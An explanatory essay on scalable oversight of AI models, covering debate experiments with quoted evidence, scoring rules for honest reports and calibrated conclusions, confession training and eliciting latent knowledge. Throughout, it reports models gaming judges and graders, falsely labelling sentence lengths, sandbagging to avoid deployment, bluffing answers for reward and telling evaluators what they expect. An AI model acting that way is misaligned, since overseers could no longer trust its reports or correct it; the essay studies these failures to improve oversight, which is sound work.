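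The program checks only whether the quoted words appear in the story. In one argument, a debater claims that the narrator doesn't regard a man called Gorb as a hero, and quotes "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" as evidence of the narrator's lack of faith or admiration. The program can confirm the quotation, but the judge has to decide whether it supports the debater's reading. The program also ignores punctuation, so a debater could turn a character's question into a statement and still get a match.

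Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had earlier used the same kind of story with human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. They also certified quotations, with a limit of 250 characters per turn. Both teams compared debate with a single adviser who argued for an answer assigned at random, and who was therefore wrong half the time. The table gives the judges' accuracy:

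| Experiment | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters, human judges | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater, human judges | not tested | 80% | 78% |

GPT-4's debates were no better than its advice, perhaps because it was a poor debater. About a third of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, and it was bad at arguing for the wrong answer.

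The results with human debaters suggest that having an opponent mattered more than the amount of verified evidence. Lone advisers revealed 5.8 percent of the story on average and debaters 3.5 percent, yet judges were more accurate after debates. Michael and colleagues think that a judge can give some credit to a claim that an opponent could have refuted but didn't, whereas a lone adviser has to back up everything with quotations. The two conditions were run in different months with partly different people, so some of the difference in accuracy could have other causes.

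Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately. Their model judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue and most accurate when they could only quote. Adding the debaters' own words to the quotations made the judge less accurate because it helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the debater with the right one.

This is good evidence for giving judges quotations, but weaker evidence for the matching program. The debaters who could only argue had no quotations, so the test doesn't compare checked quotations with unchecked ones. The judge also sometimes believed quotations labelled unverified, despite its instructions, so an overseer would do better to delete quotations that fail the match than to label them.

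Overseers may still need arguments despite this result. The questions came from a reading test, where a few passages can often settle which answer is right. An agent's log, by contrast, may record every timeout but not the cause, which would have to be inferred.

### When there is nothing to quote

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports debates on nine tasks. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and a tool verified the passages they quoted. In the other six, which included maths, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

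When the article was hidden, judges did better with a debate than with no help, but worse than when they could read it. On the other tasks, debate helped judges who were weaker than the debaters only slightly or not at all. Judges did better with a debate than with a lone adviser on every task, but Kenton and colleagues call the adviser a weak baseline because it argued for the wrong answer half the time.

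So debate helped less where there was no hidden text to quote. Perhaps most of the benefit came from the quotations, which gave the judge facts it lacked. But a judge who can't see the article also starts close to chance, so it has more room to improve. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that models may have had little practice at judging debates, because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly.

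Still earlier debates on the same kind of reading question, which had only one or two turns, did not help judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three reasons that Michael and colleagues gave for their success: their debates were longer, the judge could ask questions, and the judge couldn't read the story at all. Khan and colleagues later found that letting human judges ask questions did not change their accuracy, and that model judges did best after one or two rounds. The most plausible of the three reasons is therefore that the judge couldn't read the story.

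### What has changed since 2024

The models in these experiments are long out of date. Hiding the story was also an artificial handicap, since GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5 percent of the questions correctly when it could read the story. An overseer of a current model is more likely to be able to read everything but not follow it. Newer experiments mostly use tasks like that.

Researchers have also started to train models through debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises two results from 2026. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task) compared with ordinary feedback from an AI model. In the other, debate in front of a weaker judge improved accuracy in maths, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A program that checks quotations for an exact match is much harder to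 exploit, so this risk probably arises mostly when arguments are judged.

**Controversial claims with cited sources.** Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones, before and after talking to either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. All the AIs had reference sources to cite.

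Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single adviser. The advantage of debate was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the result for sceptics could be due to chance.

Citations did little to protect people from a lone adviser with the wrong answer. Of the participants who started with the right answer and then met such an adviser, only 49.3 percent still had it at the end. Few readers will check a citation, and even a genuine source may not support the claim.

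**Labels for training.** In experiments by Elasky and colleagues (May 2026), the judge's verdict stood in for a training reward. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so a critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. In the three model pairings where the critic helped, it raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points compared with when the judge heard only from the model that wrote the answer.

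Much of this came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. This is useful for training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

The critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the proposed program fails. An overseer could go further and run the program on that input, treating the critic's objection as an observational claim instead of judging how convincing it sounds.

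In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. A judge can treat a critic's objection as a reason to stop checking, so developers should measure whether their judges do this.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) changes the debaters' goal to finding the *crux* of their disagreement, which can be a disputed premise, a step of inference or a smaller question. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The paper uses 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right.

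Weak judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with ordinary debate. They did better than in ordinary debate when they read independent arguments from the two models, scoring 57.0 percent.

The crux seems well suited to an overseer who wants to check premises and inferences differently, because it shows which kind of claim is in dispute. In this experiment, however, the judges hardly had to check anything, because the two models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, then accepted their answer at least 99.5 percent of the time, so most of the errors must have come from models agreeing on the wrong answer. A judge who always believed the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than with the new method, though an overseer may not know which model is stronger.

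Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the danger of false agreement and assume that the models are trying to be honest. A safer version of the method would stop once the models had found the crux of their disagreement, then check that point against a record or source, or give it to a judge. The overall accuracies that Jiang and colleagues report also combine disputed premises with disputed inferences, so we can't tell from them whether the method works better for one than for the other.

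**Human and model judges.** *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* (October 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to debate little-known facts about science and technology, with no text to quote. The researchers recruited 507 people across all experiments and made sure about half began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. With a lone adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The improvement from debate is real, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88 percent with verified quotations. The questions and the judges' starting beliefs differed too much between the studies to tell how much of that gap the quotations explain, but we would expect such a gap if judges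 need something they can trust besides the debaters' word.

Model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. The larger models were still more accurate than the people, because they already knew more. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, model judges that imitated particular kinds of people were also more accurate than the human judges, at 78.5 versus 70.1 percent, but in Khan and colleagues' experiment the human judges were more accurate. A developer can't assume that either kind of judge will be better at a new task.

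### Can the opponent quote the rest?

The main objection to checking only quotations is that a genuine quotation can make a bad argument look good. Suppose a story says, "Nobody on board believed that the captain was dead." A debater who quotes "the captain was dead" will pass the check, and a judge who has learned to trust verified quotations may believe the captain died. Or the debater may quote a whole passage fairly and draw a conclusion it doesn't support, as with Gorb and the goodbye.

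Defenders of debate can reply that the opponent has read the same story and can quote the rest of the sentence. The experiments partly support this reply. When judges with a lone adviser went wrong, a dishonest adviser had withheld the key evidence in 52 percent of cases in Michael and colleagues' experiment and 74 percent in Khan and colleagues'. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, didn't get it, and couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding any. If the adviser was, an opponent who knows the story can show it by quoting the missing passage.

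But opponents often fail to do so. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67 percent of the debates that judges got wrong. Often the debater never used a passage in the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved a false claim. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong.

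Khan and colleagues' judges reached the wrong verdict in only 12 percent of debates, so poor quotations contributed to a wrong verdict in about 8 percent of all debates. Better debaters should miss fewer passages. They will also be better at misleading the judge, but in Khan and colleagues' tests the honest side gained more, and judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

Judges seem to have rarely made bad inferences. Khan and colleagues found an invalid leap of logic in only 2 percent of the debates that judges got wrong. This is probably due more to the questions than to the judges' skill, since a question that a few passages can settle doesn't require much inference. Harder tasks also leave more room for obfuscated arguments, whose flaws the opponent can't locate.

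In 26 percent of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. For instance, no single sentence proves that a character never apologises. The honest debater in the pixel game had the same problem when it needed to show a black pixel.

The program that checks quotations could also run searches that a debater asks for and show the judge the results. "The log contains no timeouts before 02:00" would then be as easy to verify as a quoted line. If the program also showed a few lines on either side of every quotation, it would expose the trick with the captain before the opponent said anything. The judge would have more to read, but she would depend less on the opponent's skill.

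Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when every quotation is fair and the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater can influence what else the judge takes away from the debate by choosing which accurate statements to make.

In the server case, one debater could quote the 01:55 deployment and the first timeout just after it. The other could quote the schedule, which has a backup job starting at 02:00, and the line of code showing that the deployment only changed the colour of a button. All four quotations would pass the automatic check, and the last two would badly weaken the argument that the deployment caused the timeouts. But if the first debater then quoted the previous night's log, with the same backup job and no timeouts, the backup would look like a less likely cause too. None of these files records what slowed the server down, so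 the judge would have to weigh the explanations or ask the engineer to test one.

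## Should honesty training score reports and conclusions by different rules?

If nobody can test whether the deployment caused the timeouts, the agent can still say how likely it is. Suppose it says 70 percent, and the engineer later finds that something else caused them. The agent was wrong but may have been honest, since conclusions held with 70 percent confidence should turn out false about three times in ten. It has no such excuse for reporting 4,120 timeouts when the log it just searched contains 412.

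This contrast is the argument for using two rules in honesty training. Developers would score a report by whether it matches the record, and a conclusion by whether the model's confidence matches how often such conclusions are true.

### Scoring a report by match

Under the first rule, a report that contradicts a record the model had in front of it is a misreport, whatever the cause. The model may have misread the count, made it up or lied about it. A training program usually can't tell which, because execution records show what happened but not necessarily what the model judged to be true when it reported (*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, 2026).

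The rule is strict but largely fair to an agent that can search the log again before writing. However, a model that often misreads tables would score badly without ever lying, so developers shouldn't present a low match score as a high rate of lying.

Honesty training has to score a report against the record the model had. With the jammed wind gauge, "The gauge shows no wind" is a correct report even on a windy day. "There was no wind" is a conclusion, and the model should be less confident in it if it has reason to suspect the gauge.

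### Scoring a conclusion by its confidence

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that the deployment caused the timeouts. The agent's score then depends on what it says:

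| Stated confidence | Score if true | Score if false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the right probability is *q* and the agent states *p*, its average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where lower is better. Changing *p* affects only the second term, so the agent does best by stating *q*. If *q* is 70 percent, exaggerating to 90 percent worsens its average score as much as retreating to 50.

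The score also rewards investigating. An agent that always says 50 percent and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but it averages 0.25. An agent that investigates until it can say 95 percent, and is right 95 percent of the time, averages less than 0.05.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring rule that doesn't require the model to state probabilities. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold written into the question. If a model answers with probability *p* of being right, it scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is above *t*.

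With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Answering at 80 percent confidence then gains 0.2 points on average, and answering at 70 percent loses 0.2. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing.

This rule would have kept the agent from offering a diagnosis it was 70 percent sure of, although the engineer might well want to follow a lead that is probably right. Under the Brier score, the agent can still report the diagnosis along with its confidence, so that score seems better suited to diagnoses. The threshold suits cases where someone will act on the answer without asking how sure the model is.

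Developers can apply either rule only if they know the outcome. Finding out whether the deployment was to blame may mean undoing it, so they can score only some conclusions this way. They also need to score many conclusions to judge an agent's calibration, because a single wrong diagnosis is almost no evidence about it. Even a perfectly calibrated agent that gives 100 independent diagnoses at 70 percent confidence will usually be right between 61 and 79 times.

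Match scoring and the Brier score are similar. If the agent had to state every claim with full confidence, its Brier score would be 0 for a true claim and 1 for a false one. Under the match rule, the agent also may not hedge when it could settle the question by looking at the record.

### Paying a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately from everything else. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a *confession*, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep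 its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That share counts every case, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a quarter of all cases, it would have concealed or missed about 18 percent of its violations.

OpenAI also tested a weak judge, one that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that didn't have that many words, and the judge became worse at noticing violations as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

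Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this with an example in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader is more likely to earn the reward. If the model then denies cheating in its confession, it might also have a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. But it can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick, so an honest confession is more likely to be rewarded.

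This argument works well for a model that can identify what it did wrong, but less well when the model reports that nothing went wrong, because the judge then has to check the whole answer. A more capable model might also learn which denials its judge will accept.

Neither of these accounts separates misreported actions from mistaken conclusions. The closest evidence is Barak and colleagues' finding that confessions were more likely to fail after confusion than after intentional misbehaviour. We would expect this, since a model can't admit a mistake it hasn't noticed. But confusion can cause either a misread log or a bad inference, so the finding doesn't show which kind of claim confessions work better for.

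One result from their follow-up comes closer. They compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, and on most tests the trained model was more likely to admit that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. It got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50 percent. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. A judge can check the wrong answers against the transcript, but there may be no record of the motive.

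The developers' public guidance covers accurate reporting and appropriate confidence together. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of the document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave, organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A false report of an action and an overconfident conclusion would both violate this value.

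*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that models must make their actions legible and flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight. However, OpenAI now lets users override the duty to control and communicate side effects. Mowshowitz contrasts these rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue.

With either kind of guidance, a developer must still decide how many points to deduct for a misreport compared with an overconfident guess. The guidance also describes an aim rather than current behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

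### Choosing the easier test

If reports and conclusions are scored by different rules, a model has a reason to word its claims so that the more lenient rule applies. Suppose the agent remembers a count of 4,120 timeouts and is 90 percent sure of it. If it reports the count as an observation, it has a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 1, so its average penalty is 0.10. If it writes "I infer, with 90 percent confidence, that there were 4,120 timeouts", its average penalty under the Brier score is 0.09. If the developer triples the penalty for misreports, the average penalty for the observation rises to 0.30, while the average for the inference stays at 0.09. The agent should search the log again, which would bring its expected penalty close to zero, but it can avoid most of the penalty just by changing the wording.

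A model can also label a conclusion as a report, writing "The log shows that the deployment overloaded the database" to avoid having its confidence tested.

The remedy is again to classify each claim by whether the record can settle it, whatever the model calls it. The inferred count would still get a match score, because the agent had the log. The statement about the database would count as a conclusion. Since the agent expressed no doubt, the grader would treat the statement as fully confident and give it a score of 1 if it was false. This method depends on the grader sorting claims correctly, though, and training will tend to push the model toward claims that the grader missorts.

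A model can also switch from one kind of claim to another instead of rewording the same one. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when training teaches a model to do this. In one task, a small model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer that the function is buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a program can confirm by running the function. It can also answer that the function is correct, which no set of tests can prove. The model receives a reward of *r* for a working example of a bug and a fixed reward of *b* for answering "correct", whether or not the function is correct.

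Calling a buggy program "correct" is a bluff that always earns a reward of *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* only if the model's example works, so it earns *pr* on average, where *p* is the model's success rate. One model's examples worked 73.5 percent of the time before this training. For that model, *r* must be at least 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times *b* for honest attempts to earn as much as bluffing.

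This comparison predicted the results well. Across seven combinations of model and task, when honest attempts received more reward on average, no run ended with a model that nearly always bluffed. In six of the seven, when honest attempts received sufficiently less reward, every run ended with a model that nearly always bluffed.

Rewarding checkable claims too heavily causes the opposite problem. When the average reward for an honest attempt was three times that for a bluff, two models learned to report bugs that weren't there and recognised only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct.

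The right balance also shifts as the model improves. In a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with generous rewards for checkable answers and then reduced the rewards. The model stayed at least 67 percent honest in three runs, while models trained at the reduced level from the start were at most 47 percent honest.

These models had fewer than four billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately left "correct" unchecked. But developers do something similar if they reward a coding agent for writing "Done" without checking it. In the same logic task, where a program can verify a proof of either answer, rewarding only valid proofs kept the models at least 90 percent honest. Most of an agent's conclusions have no such proof, so the nearest equivalent is to reward them only after someone learns the outcome.

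### Hedging, omission and flattering the grader

Any penalty for false claims gives a model a reason to make fewer claims. To detect this, Yang and colleagues propose comparing three reports that an evaluator writes on the same finished piece of work: one overstated, one faithful and one over-hedged. All three should get the same credit for the work but different scores for the reporting.

The plugin that passed a 19-millisecond test and then hung for its user illustrates the difference between overstated, faithful and over-hedged reports. In an overstated report, the AI would promise that the plugin will start normally. In a faithful one, it would say that the plugin started in a test with a stand-in for the program that loads it, and that nobody has yet tried it in the real program. In an over-hedged one, it might say only that the plugin may or may not work. A grader that only subtracts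 points for false claims would rate the last two equally, although the user can learn what to test next only from the faithful report.

In another of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one it had only imported the necessary code. To correct the report faithfully, the agent would keep the claim for the other six places and flag the one without a tooltip. If it withdrew the whole claim instead, it would avoid the penalty, but the user would no longer know what it had done.

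Rewarding every true statement would encourage padding. A developer can instead fix the questions in advance, such as whether each required feature works and how the agent tested it, and count a missing answer as a failure. The list of instructions in a confession partly serves this purpose. But Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly answer every question people ask and still not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

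Graders are the other weak point. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that simulates software environments by predicting what a tool will return after an agent's action. Another language model graded these predictions on a rubric. The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, or to repeat key terms from the grader's instructions. This raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

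The Qwen Team made three changes:

- For a subset of the training data, a program checked the prediction and gave a score that no phrasing could influence. These scores made up a tenth of the total reward.
- The judge sorted the content by type and required an exact match wherever only one output was possible, so praise inserted there earned nothing.
- A program extracted the prediction before the judge saw it, which kept any praise in the simulator's reasoning from affecting the score.

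They report that their solutions were effective, but not how much each one contributed. The second change is a small version of the two-rule scheme. It uses matching where the record determines the answer and a judge for the rest. They had also tried a reward based on whether a judge thought a prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment, but the simulator barely learned anything. The judge often rejected predictions identical or nearly identical to the real output. When a developer has the real output, comparing it with the prediction is a much better test than asking whether the prediction looks real.

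The simulator was predicting observations rather than reporting on its own work, but a coding agent could easily learn to write the same sentence about a database it had never updated. Yang and colleagues warn that if developers train agents to satisfy their detector, the agents may learn to evade it instead of reporting more accurately. Nobody has yet tested whether training on such feedback makes reports more faithful without slowing the work.

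### Reports that no record can settle

Some of an agent's claims are about its own reasoning. If it writes "I considered the backup job and ruled it out", a log can show whether it opened the server's schedule but not whether it weighed what it read there. Overseers can't apply the match rule to such a claim because they have no record of the reasoning to compare it with.

A similar difficulty arises when the model knows facts that its overseer can't observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about such facts. Friedl and colleagues call a fact *latent* for someone who can't observe it directly. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

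In one of their examples, a model is trained to say whether code is correct, and an engineer provides the answers. The model could learn to say what is true or what the engineer would believe. Both habits earn full marks as long as the engineer is right. If the model is later given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, the first habit would lead it to report the flaw and the second to approve the code.

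Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on a model's behaviour alone can't guarantee the first habit, even if all the feedback during training is correct. If the feedback contains mistakes that follow a pattern the model can learn, any model that performs as well as possible under that feedback will say what the evaluator believes.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is. It assumes that training is equally likely to produce any model that performs as well as possible, whereas real training might be more likely to produce the honest one. But it is a good reason for caution about conclusions that nobody will ever check. A model can match every record and be well calibrated on every diagnosis that engineers later confirm, and still give them the diagnoses they expect to hear in the other cases.

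Confessions may have this problem too. Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession can draw on the internal activity that produced its answer, so it may have information about its reasoning that an outsider lacks. They hadn't yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's. If models don't, a confession may be only an inference from the transcript, which another reader could make just as well.

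Their comparison with *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which a second model reads the first one's written reasoning, is mildly discouraging. When monitors had to judge whether something such as a hint had influenced an answer, they often did worse with the confession than with the written reasoning, though the tests weren't designed for confessions.

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model. The simplest is a *linear probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted one before their training began, and on one version of their logic task it could still read the true answer after the model had started to bluff. They could fit and test the probe because they knew the right answers, which an overseer doesn't know when the fact is latent.

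Other tools use a language model to translate internal activity into text. For example, the *activation oracles* of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) are language models trained to explain such activity. Friedl and colleagues cite them among the methods for predicting what a model believes.

The model's activity is a record in the sense used here, because the model didn't write it as a report. The translation is another model's interpretation of that record, so it can be wrong in the same ways as any other inference. Developers can measure how often the translator is wrong by training models to hide known facts and checking whether it finds them. But if they reward models when the translations of their activity look honest, they may teach the models to fool the translator.

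For now, these translations are better for deciding where to look than for setting rewards. If a tool's translation suggests that the agent was thinking about a backup job that its report never mentions, the engineer can check the server's schedule to see whether the job exists, without having to decide whether the translation was accurate.
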